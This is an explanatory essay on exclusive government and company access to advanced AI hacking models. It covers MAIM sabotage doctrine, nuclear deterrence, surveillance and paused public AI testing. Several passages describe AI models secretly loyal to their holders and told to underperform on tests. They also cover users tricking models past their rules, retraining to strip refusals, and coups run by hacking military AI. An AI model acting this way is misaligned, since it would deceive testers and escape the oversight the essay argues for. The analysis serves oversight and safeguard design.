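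AI cuts the cost of skilled labour for attackers and defenders, but only for organisations that can put it to use. In Britain's early 2026 tests, each attempt cost £65. At that rate, a hostile state could try to hack 1,000 foreign hospitals for £65,000, about one security specialist's yearly pay. The cost of defending them depends on how the country organises its defence. If every hospital had to hire its own specialist, it would cost £65 million a year. A national agency that scanned all the hospitals with the same model and sent them the repairs would cost far less, although each hospital would still have to install them.

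A state with exclusive access to a new model can spend the first months fixing vulnerabilities in its own systems, so that a rival who later has an equal model finds fewer ways in. It can also collect exploits for breaking into the rival's networks. These exploits lose value as others catch up, so the state has a reason to use them early, probably to plant hidden access for later. It also has a reason to wait, because an exploit can become worthless once the victim notices it. There is no public case of a state rushing an operation because it expected its lead in AI to end.

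Repairs to common software protect everybody who runs it, including rivals. China Books Review's *Before parity* notes that China benefits when American companies patch global platforms. But the essay also suggests that China's push for homegrown software could become a greater source of vulnerability than American sanctions. Foreign companies with the best models won't scan Chinese software to fix it, so Chinese engineers will have to find its flaws themselves, and foreign spies may find some of them first.

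Poor countries have a worse problem. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the term "trailing-edge organisations" for underfunded bodies with old systems. These bodies cannot absorb AI defences, but their attackers have AI. Woodward and Rogoyski also apply the term to whole states. In 2022, before any of these models existed, Costa Rica declared a national emergency over a ransomware campaign against its government.

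Some help does reach such countries for free. In July 2025 an AI agent at Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about, and a fix came out before they could exploit it. The fix was available to every SQLite user, but it would not have reached an organisation whose supplier no longer updates its equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski think a state with little money would almost certainly get more protection by spending it on prompt patching, careful handling of passwords and network monitoring than on training a model.

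### China's controls and China's fears

China can also restrict access to its AI models. Since 2023 its rules have required many developers to file their generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public. Compliance Week observes that Washington assembled its controls on finished models within a month, whereas Beijing could extend its existing procedure with a few additions. Some countries treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn them that Beijing might stop the releases, for example if somebody used a model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could not recall the models already published, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

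Chinese and American officials also worry about different things. A participant in unofficial talks between the two countries writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that policymakers and industry in China still use "AI safety" mainly for existing, practical matters, including American chip restrictions and content rules. They see American controls on AI as one of the dangers. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* quotes Washington's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which gives them some reason to think so. The same article says that American officials restricted models partly because they suspected Chinese groups would use the models against American infrastructure. The 2025 espionage campaign gives that suspicion some support.

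*Before parity* raises the idea of offering China highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. Now that a Chinese open-weight model roughly matches Mythos 5 on test networks, the offer would have to include a newer model, and American hawks would object much more strongly.

### Nuclear forces that can survive an attack

A second-strike force is the part of a nuclear arsenal that could still retaliate after a surprise attack. States hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. As long as enough missiles would survive, attacking first is suicidal, even for a country that is much stronger in every other way.

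AI might threaten nuclear missiles carried on trucks and submarines by helping an attacker find them. A model that combined satellite images, radio intercepts and sonar recordings could narrow the search. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Hacking could also blind the systems that warn of an attack, or block the order to retaliate.

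Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 59% chance of destroying all five (0.9⁵). At 99% for each submarine, that rises to 95%. This still leaves a 5% chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities, and few leaders would accept that risk. A successful cyberattack might be worse for the defender, because the same flaw could disable all five submarines at once.

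There are good reasons to doubt that hacking could disable a rival's nuclear forces. States isolate their nuclear networks and keep backups, and an attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. British submarines also carry a handwritten letter, locked in a safe where hackers cannot reach it, in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. There is no public evidence that AI has made any country's second-strike force unreliable.

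A government that knows its rival has secret AI, but not what the AI can do, may still react out of fear by keeping its missiles on higher alert or letting more officers order a launch. Either step makes an accidental war more likely. States with small arsenals, such as China, have the least room for error. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia.

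### The proposal to sabotage bids for dominance

Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expect the leader in AI to become strong enough to shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force. Some hope for a gentler outcome, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines the United States first ensuring its victory and then offering China a deal that includes non-interference in China's affairs and a share of the benefits. China would have to trust the United States to keep the deal, even though the United States would no longer need China's consent.

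*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale, argues that rivals would therefore try to stop any country from reaching that position. It calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance because each knows that others would sabotage it.

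A state could begin sabotaging a rival's AI project by spying on it and covertly interfering with a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with hacking tools and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already roughly describes the position of the great powers, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept some form of inspection.

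MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. But under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on an estimate of somebody else's research. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined programme, which could spread its work over many sites.

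Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state's intelligence agencies may miss a breakthrough that needs few chips, or may mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and lead the state to attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear red lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power that misread its rival could usually wait a little longer before acting. A state that expects its rival's AI to improve very fast may think it cannot wait.

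### When a rival would strike early

Some invented numbers illustrate the rival's choice. Suppose it would lose 100 units if it were dominated. With covert sabotage, it would lose 5 units and have a 30% chance of stopping the leader. With a missile attack on data centres, it would lose 60 units, mostly because of retaliation, and have an 80% chance.

expected loss = cost of the action + chance that the leader still achieves dominance × 100

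| Chance of dominance if nobody interferes | Wait | Covert sabotage | Missile attack | Smallest loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 62 | Wait |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 70 | Covert sabotage |
| 90% | 90 | 68 | 78 | Covert sabotage |
| 90%, and the leader's cyber defences are much better | 90 | 90.5 | 78 | Missile attack |

In the last row, covert sabotage works only 5% of the time. Better cybersecurity at AI companies has many benefits, such as keeping criminals away from the model weights, but here it makes the rival's mildest way of interfering mostly ineffective, which leaves missiles as its best choice. This result depends on how much harm the rival is assumed to suffer from retaliation. A government that expected nuclear war to follow a missile attack would put that harm at 100 or more and would never choose to attack.

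The rival's estimate of the chance of dominance matters most. With these numbers, covert sabotage is a better choice than waiting once the rival puts that chance above about 17%, and a missile attack is better than waiting above 75%. Exclusive access can raise the estimate even if the AI is mediocre, because the rival sees a government putting secret models on military networks and has to guess how capable they are.

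Inspection could lower the estimate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed device that would sit inside AI chips and let their owner prove what the chips had been used for. Countries that distrust each other could each supply part of the protection, so that none had to rely on a rival's design. Inspectors would also examine about one device in a thousand very closely. If somebody slipped 1,000 tampered devices into the supply, that check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Stealing a single model takes only one compromised device, so the check is much better at exposing a large secret project than a small theft.

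### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. It used two on Japan, which surrendered within days, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. After the war, the monopoly reassured Western Europe and made it easier for the United States to send most of its soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to attack.

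The American atomic monopoly did little to make Stalin give way. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies sustained West Berlin by flying in supplies.

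The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. Using them on Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people and might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. Some American officers and writers wanted to attack before Stalin had a bomb of his own, but Truman refused. He may have thought there was plenty of time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely take place in mid-1953. It took place in August 1949, after spies had given Soviet scientists the design of an American bomb.

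Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the four years of the American atomic monopoly as a warning to anyone who expects a permanent lead in AI, and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only two to three months. The comparison is fair for the models of 2026, but weaker against the dominance doctrine, which predicts that AI, unlike plutonium, will improve itself and widen the gap. Hacking is also far easier to use than an atomic bomb, since a government can do it secretly and without killing anyone. A state with a monopoly on superhuman hacking would probably use it all the time and steal a great deal. It probably could not force a rival to give up territory that way, since the atomic monopoly did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

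The American nuclear monopoly led an ally to develop its own weapons. British scientists had helped make the first bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

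## What exclusive access changes between governments and their citizens

Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of these people can refuse, and this has limited rulers even where the law did not.

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough members got into the building to vote the declaration down within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the vote partly to the passivity of the soldiers and police. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years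 but had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

Forethought argues that governments' dependence on their citizens' work spreads power through society, and that AI labour could end that dependence. Autonomous drones and robots would fight in place of soldiers who might refuse. An AI tax inspector would not refuse an improper order unless somebody had trained it to. The US federal government got about 84% of its revenue in 2024 from individual income and payroll taxes. If AI companies came to earn much of the national income, a government could raise its revenue from a few of them and need its citizens' work much less. Strikes would also lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

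Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their people. Norway, the usual counterexample, remained democratic after finding oil, but it already had strong institutions by then. The comparison is therefore more worrying for countries with weak institutions.

A government with better weapons still depends on people to operate them, and those people can refuse, as when a tank crew abandons its tank. Better weapons reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade, while full automation could reduce it to almost nobody. Suppose each person involved in an illegal plan has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain if the plan needs 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 18% if it needs twenty and 3% if it needs three. These figures are only a rough guide because real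 accomplices influence one another, but a plan that needs fewer people is easier to hide.

AI could refuse illegal orders too, if its developer trained it to, and Forethought expects public pressure for this, above all in armies. But whoever controls the training decides what the model refuses. A few people with exclusive access to the unrestricted version, which refuses least, could use it for hacking, planning and legal work without having to recruit people, even in a country whose army was still entirely human.

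### How access narrows within an institution

Forethought expects access to shrink in stages, starting with developers restricting their most dangerous models. Developers already do this, but so far they have relaxed the restrictions fairly quickly. Within seven months, Anthropic went from choosing about 40 recipients for its first Mythos model to taking applications for the latest one. Companies have a commercial reason to widen access. A single national AI project would have no competitors and much less reason to share.

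Next, AI replaces the companies' staff. Companies currently need many researchers to work with the newest models, often in versions with few safeguards. Those researchers are also potential witnesses, and some of them presumably told reporters how powerful the unreleased models had become. If AI did all the research, which it does not yet do, a few executives could direct it with hardly anyone watching.

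Senior people may claim exemptions from the rules on grounds such as productivity or national security. They could also give their own projects more computing power, which would widen the gap between their AI and everyone else's. No president or chief executive is known to have had a private, unmonitored copy of a frontier model.

So far, whole agencies have gained access that others lack. Under the August framework, officials can apparently use a new model for up to 30 days while most of its developer's staff cannot. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov. Both arrangements leave fewer outsiders able to notice misuse. But they still involve many officials, and the framework requires detailed logs, so they are some way from the personal control that Forethought fears.

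The holders might also hide how good their AI is. Forethought suggests they could tell a model secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests. In September 2025 California passed a law meant to address part of this problem. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. But a summary written by the company would not expose an executive who was deceiving the company's own testers.

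### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Someone with exclusive access to superhuman hacking could take over an army's automated weapons, disabling some and turning others against the government. Forethought thinks this would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of those weapons, because the weapons might share the same flaws. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had routinely found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. But an army today consists mostly of people, and disabling a fighter jet would not give a hacker control of its pilot.

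A second possibility is to build a new force in secret. A head of state could abuse military purchasing to equip a personal guard, or a company could build robot factories for civilian goods and then switch them to weapons. Private armies have been hard to hide because so many people had to build and staff them. Forethought's scenario therefore depends on AI and robots that can do nearly all of that work. Even then, the factories would use a lot of electricity and raw material, which suppliers might notice or foreign satellites might detect.

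A leader who already holds office could instead use AI to remove the checks on his power one at a time. It could help him win elections, find loopholes in the constitution, choose which opponents to buy off and prepare a justification for each step. Political scientists call this gradual process backsliding, and it can happen without robots or AI. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won about 53% of the vote in Hungary, which gave it two thirds of the seats in parliament. A year later it used that majority to adopt a new constitution without the opposition's support. AI that could do the work of a very large legal staff could help a leader search for many such openings at once.

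That advantage exists only if the opposition has no comparable model. In 2026 the opposition has one comparable to the restricted models that have been announced. Outside a few restricted fields, the public model Fable performs about as well as Mythos, so an opposition party can get legal and political advice roughly as good as a president can get from Mythos. A president could still gain an advantage from access to a much better model that its developer never released.

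| Route | What it requires | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking automated forces | An army that relies on autonomous weapons, flaws common to many of them, and hackers far ahead of the defenders | AI that writes exploits very well; weapons with security flaws | An army with few human soldiers; proof that AI can take over many defended systems at once |
| Secretly building a force | Factories that run almost without people, money, and a way to avoid notice | Very rich AI companies; cheap drones | Robots that can replace most factory workers |
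| Eroding checks from within | A leader in office, and AI much better at politics and law than anything the opposition has | Leaders with broad legal and emergency powers | Evidence of such AI in the hands of one side only |

### What past coups suggest

Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions (perhaps a couple of thousand soldiers). The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled the data, found 457 attempts, so about half failed. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. The historical total is therefore weak evidence about the risk in a country like the United States, but the smaller coups show that plotters don't have to defeat the rest of the army if it stays in barracks.

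In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh explains why it often does. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already succeeded. A government can use the same method. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio. Conscripts who heard him on transistor radios refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

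Forethought describes a coup in which officers hack an AI system that the whole military uses for advice, and use it to tell every unit at the same moment that the coup is complete. This would work best in a military that relied on a single system. The Pentagon has agreements with four AI developers for its classified networks, which makes such a coup harder, although a good hacker might compromise more than one system.

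The evidence about small forces may not apply to automated armies. A few battalions were enough because thousands of other soldiers decided to stay out of the fight, and autonomous weapons would not make that decision. If they had orders to defend the legislature, a false broadcast would not make them stand aside, and the plotters would have to defeat or hijack them all. If they had orders to obey the president, an appeal like de Gaulle's would have no effect on them.

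### What Mythos changed

Mythos Preview restarted the argument about how close AI-assisted coups are. People who think it brought them closer argue that plotters would need fewer accomplices. A group that wanted to cut off communications or electricity during a disputed election used to need a team of skilled hackers. With a model like Mythos, a handful of people might do it, and they would not have to beat the army if they could paralyse the government's response for a day.

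But disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it. NotPetya and the ransomware campaign against Costa Rica both did serious damage, yet neither brought down a government. A plotter would still need people with guns to obey him afterwards, and Mythos does not supply them.

Project Glasswing gave many defenders Mythos before attackers had anything like it, and open-weight models roughly caught up within months. This spread makes it harder for one group to hold a monopoly, but it also lets many more groups cause disruption. Of Forethought's three routes, Mythos makes hacking automated forces somewhat more plausible, but those forces do not exist yet.

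The debate is also about who chose the recipients. Anthropic alone picked them in April and may well have chosen sensibly, but anyone planning a coup would now have a good reason to infiltrate or threaten the people who make such choices. The government has also had a say since June, but there are still no published criteria the public can use to judge the choices either of them makes.

### Surveillance and selective enforcement

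A government can gain a great deal of power over its citizens without a coup. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or about one watcher for every sixty people. Few countries would pay for that, and the watchers could be lazy, sympathetic or indiscreet.

AI makes it cheap to read what a government collects. Suppose a government could collect 5,000 words a day from each of 340 million Americans. The cheapest commercial models of 2025 charged about 13 cents to read a million words, so reading everything would have cost about $220,000 a day, or $80 million a year. The NSA's leaked 2013 budget was $10.8 billion. Sorting and checking the results would add to the cost, but money would no longer be much of an obstacle.

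Bulk reading of this kind therefore needs no restricted model. It is limited by law and by the difficulty of collecting the words. Some collection is already easy, because the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data. Mass surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. Exclusive access matters more for what people try to keep private. An agency with better hacking tools could get into more phones, and one that knew of a practical weakness in common encryption could read messages their senders believed were safe. No American agency is known to have used a restricted model against Americans in this way.

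Forethought also expects cheap AI labour to make selective enforcement easier. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A tax office with 1,000 inspectors who each complete 50 investigations a year would need 200 of them for a year to investigate 10,000 donors to the opposition, and one of the 200 might do what Walters did, or call a newspaper. If AI could do each investigation for $50, the job would cost $500,000 and involve very few people.

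Each of those cases might be legally sound, since many people make mistakes on their tax returns. The abuse would lie in the choice of whom to investigate, which a court examining a single return would probably never see. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI in policing and benefits already strains legal protections, such as due process, that assume a human decision-maker. A fairer government could use the same AI to check every return by the same standard, leaving less room for favouritism than human inspectors do. Outsiders would need to see the AI's instructions to tell which way their government was using it.

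### CAISI's missing evaluations

Legislators cannot limit a power they do not know about. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that it was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that programme in 2015. Some members of the intelligence committees had known about it earlier but could not tell voters, so public debate could not begin until an insider broke the rules.

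CAISI's published evaluations were one of the few ways for the public to learn what government testers had found about AI systems. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House had already removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a passage about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

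On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His letter supported the NSA's new role and agreed that foreign theft of the technology was a danger. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered in public.

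The pause was only partial at first, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, made a narrower complaint to the Commerce Secretary, that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. It also had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

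The centre has also moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would work at the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross, the two men Budd had written to. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury inconvenient findings, and others thought the move could bring the centre more money and influence. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

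Outsiders have had little more success with the framework for testing models before release. Democratic senators wrote to the White House in August to ask for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models" (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). That is an economic argument, like much of Budd's, and it may persuade more officials than a warning about coups would.

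Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal bodies for the framework's text, list of participants, terms and legal authority, and sued them on 1 September. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group needed the records quickly because Congress had until 30 September to decide whether to renew legal protections that the government said one of its AI programmes required. Without the records, members would have had to vote before the public knew how the programme worked.

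The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus, an AI researcher who has seen them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

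Members of the intelligence committees may have received classified briefings about this. If so, they can ask questions but cannot tell voters the answers, much like their predecessors before 2013.

### Whether existing checks would hold

The United States has several companies with similar models, so an executive who turned one against the country would face rivals with models about as good. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher when one project is far ahead, but still considers it serious when there are several. Competition between companies offers less protection against a government, which can obtain models from all of them. The NSA's deputy director has said that he wants to do this. Competition helps citizens mainly by giving newspapers, courts and opposition parties access to AI nearly as good as the government's. Citizens would lose that protection if officials restricted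 the best models to an approved list of users.

American government is also divided. The armed services have separate commanders, governors command the National Guard in peacetime unless the president takes it over, and most police answer to cities and counties. A rogue general would have to get past all of them. A president would face fewer obstacles, because the NSA, CISA, CAISI and the Pentagon all answer to him. In AI, the civilian bodies that might object are also weaker because of the staff cuts at CISA and the move of CAISI's leaders to the White House.

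Courts have already ruled against the government in this field. Judge Lin set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, but the ruling came six months after the dispute became public, about as long as open-weight models have taken to match a restricted one. Courts also need a plaintiff who can show harm. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted, or would soon intercept, their communications. A citizen whose phone had been hacked by a secret AI tool would have the same difficulty, whereas South Korea's parliament could act within hours because everyone could see the soldiers.

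Elections are a strong check on a leader who has become unpopular, but a weaker check on one who accumulates power gradually and uses AI to win them, as the imaginary president does in Forethought's scenario. How much AI can improve a campaign is uncertain, and an opposition with similar AI could do the same.

Company executives are probably more dangerous than heads of state if a plan to seize power depends on AI with hidden loyalties. Executives have the newest models months before any government agency does, and voters cannot remove them. Forethought thinks they are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI, which could later spread into government and military systems. A head of state is probably the greater danger if the plan depends on legal powers and emergencies. A government already has an army, a police force, tax records and the power to make law, so it needs much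 less from its AI.

The government and AI companies can restrain each other. Government testers can find out what a company is hiding, and a company can refuse to serve an illegal plan or switch off its model. Both checks weakened in 2026. The June memorandum tells agencies to stop suppliers from disabling military AI without approval, and the public can no longer read what CAISI's testers find. Fear of a corporate coup could weaken both checks further. If a president put his own allies in charge of the AI companies to prevent such a coup, he would control the companies' models as well as the army.

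## How to write and check an agreement so that power stays divided

A strong hacking model released to everyone would reach criminals too, but if only one agency has it, nobody else can tell what the agency is doing with it or do the same in return. Forethought points out that blocking everyone's access works only if nobody can get around the restriction, because otherwise the first person to do so becomes the only one with the model.

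A middle course is to let several independent bodies send requests to the model while its weights stay on guarded computers. Defenders can then use it and overseers can test it, but none of them can publish it. A few bodies may be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of losing control of its account in a year and a 50% chance of noticing when another misuses the model. With one body, the chance of a lost account is 1%, and misuse always goes unnoticed. With five, the chance that at least one loses its account is 5%, and misuse by one goes unnoticed by the other four 6% of the time. Going from five to twenty raises the chance of a lost account to 18% and can lower the chance of unnoticed misuse by only six points.

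These numbers assume that each body decides for itself whether to object. If the president ordered the misuse, the NSA, CISA and CAISI might count as one body. A better group would include an office that works for the legislature, and perhaps an ally's testers.

How widely to share access also depends on what the AI can do. Forethought would give hacking abilities first to those who secure critical systems. It would keep weapons design from most people and have several government bodies oversee it. It would share political and strategic advice with the public where possible, or at least with all parties.

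### The safeguards, in the order a drafter meets them

An agreement starts with a list of permitted uses, which stops an agency licensed to repair software from using the AI to read its citizens' phones. The Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" gives much less protection. With a list, somebody will eventually need a use that the drafters did not foresee and will have to ask permission, which is what the Pentagon disliked about Anthropic's two limits. Lists tend to fail through broad interpretation. In 2006 the US surveillance court accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations, and the public did not learn of this interpretation until 2013. A legal opinion on the agreement's terms is a warning sign if the overseers have not seen the opinion.

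A second institution should get the same version of the model on the same day as the first. Otherwise only the agency that has the model knows what it can do, and that agency can exaggerate or understate its abilities. The extra access means more accounts to guard and more skilled people to pay. This safeguard fails most plainly when one agency starts first, as the NSA did with Mythos Preview. It can also fail when an institution has formal access but too few staff to use it, and so sends the model hardly any requests.

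Two people from different institutions should have to agree before the model starts offensive work, so that no single official can use it against a personal enemy. Britain has a similar rule for much of its intelligence agencies' hacking. Under a 2016 law, a minister's warrant takes effect only once a senior judge has approved it. In urgent cases the agency can start before the judge approves the warrant, but the judge must decide within three working days.

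Two approvals add little protection if both people have the same boss. An American missile crew needs two officers to launch, but they carry out an order that the president can give alone. Approval can also become a formality, though a low refusal rate doesn't prove that it has. The US surveillance court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but in one three-month period of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially before the court approved them. An overseer should therefore worry when an approver neither refuses requests nor changes them.

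Logs let reviewers discover misuse afterwards, which may deter officials who know this. Some misuse is visible only across many sessions, so Forethought recommends that reviewers see patterns of activity together with each user's role and duties. Reviewers should also come from outside the agency. Justice Department reviewers found that an FBI analyst had searched foreign-intelligence data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and concluded that only eight of the names met the standard for a search.

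Foreign spies would also want a complete log, because it lists every flaw the agency has found and every network it has studied. Logging fails if the agency runs the model somewhere that keeps no record. An inspector can catch this by comparing the logs with the work the chips did. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours. If the logged requests account for only 600,000, a sixth of the use was not logged.

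Regular reports to the legislature ensure that some people outside the executive know about the programme. Forethought wants several members from each major party to receive them, which increases the risk of leaks. A more common problem is that members can neither check the reports nor discuss them in public, and the agency may not welcome their interest. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched a computer network used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency. The agreement can list figures that members may publish, such as how many flaws the agency found, reported and kept. The reports are inadequate if members keep learning about the programme from newspapers.

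The model itself can enforce some rules. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build secret loyalties into other AI. Even an "unrestricted" hacking model could write exploits freely but refuse to break into a political party's mail server, and it would still refuse if a plotter had won over every human approver. The model would also refuse some lawful work by mistake. It may be unable to determine whose server it is targeting, or which side is right when people dispute what the law requires.

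Users can trick a model into breaking its rules, and anyone with the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. To detect retraining, several bodies can each keep a fingerprint of the approved model, a short code computed from its weights that changes if the weights do. Inspectors can then detect tampering by comparing fingerprints, but only if they check the copy the agency actually uses. They should also send that copy unannounced requests that it ought to refuse.

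Buying from several suppliers prevents one company's flaw or hidden loyalty from spreading through every system, but it costs more and lets more people into the secret. Suppliers can also be less independent than they look. If two of them trained their models on answers from a third company's model, for instance, their systems will tend to fail the same tests. Having several suppliers protects citizens from the state less well than it protects the state from its suppliers, because it makes a supplier that objects to something easier to replace. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because other companies were willing to sell to it.

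An end date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent, though it may cut off a tool mid-operation or tempt the agency to rush. Congress let Section 215, the law behind the phone-records programme, lapse in March 2020, but an exception allowed officials to keep using it in investigations already under way. An AI licence would leave behind exploits, hidden ways into networks and perhaps copies of the weights, so the end date has to cover those too. It is a bad sign if the agency asks for an extension before anyone has reviewed the first period.

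The agreement also has to cover the software flaws the model finds. If it requires the agency to report each flaw to whoever can repair it, unless a board votes otherwise, the agency cannot quietly collect flaws that endanger its own public, though it loses some intelligence. The requirement fails if the agency can withhold flaws during a long wait for the board's vote. Those who read the logs can compare the number of flaws found with the number maintainers received, and check how long ago the oldest unreported one was found.

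### What one leader can remove

A president needs no one's permission to revoke an executive order, rewrite an agency's policy or replace an approver who works for him. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving too few to take official action.

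Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that removing some of them, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would require another party's agreement. For oversight, that is true only if the leader cannot dismiss the overseers. Even the safeguards a leader could remove alone may help, because a leader might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appeared.

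| Safeguard | A form that one leader can remove | A form that needs someone else's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | An agency's policy | A law, or contract terms that the supplier's computers enforce |
| Equal access | Two agencies under the same president | An agency and an office of the legislature |
| Approval by two parties | Two officials | An official and a judge |
| Logs | Records that the agency keeps | Copies that an outside body holds |
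| Reports | Briefings by invitation | Funding that stops if no report arrives |
| The model's own rules | Rules in a copy that the agency can retrain | Rules in a copy that the agency cannot alter alone |
| Several suppliers | A purchasing policy | A law |
| End date | A date that the agency can extend | Access that stops unless others renew it |
| Reporting flaws | A review board of officials | A legal duty that outsiders can enforce |

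The default when the parties disagree matters a great deal. Delay helps the agency if it can keep using the model until somebody stops it, but if its permission expires every month, it has to persuade the others to renew it. The June memorandum's rule against suppliers switching off military AI favours continued use.

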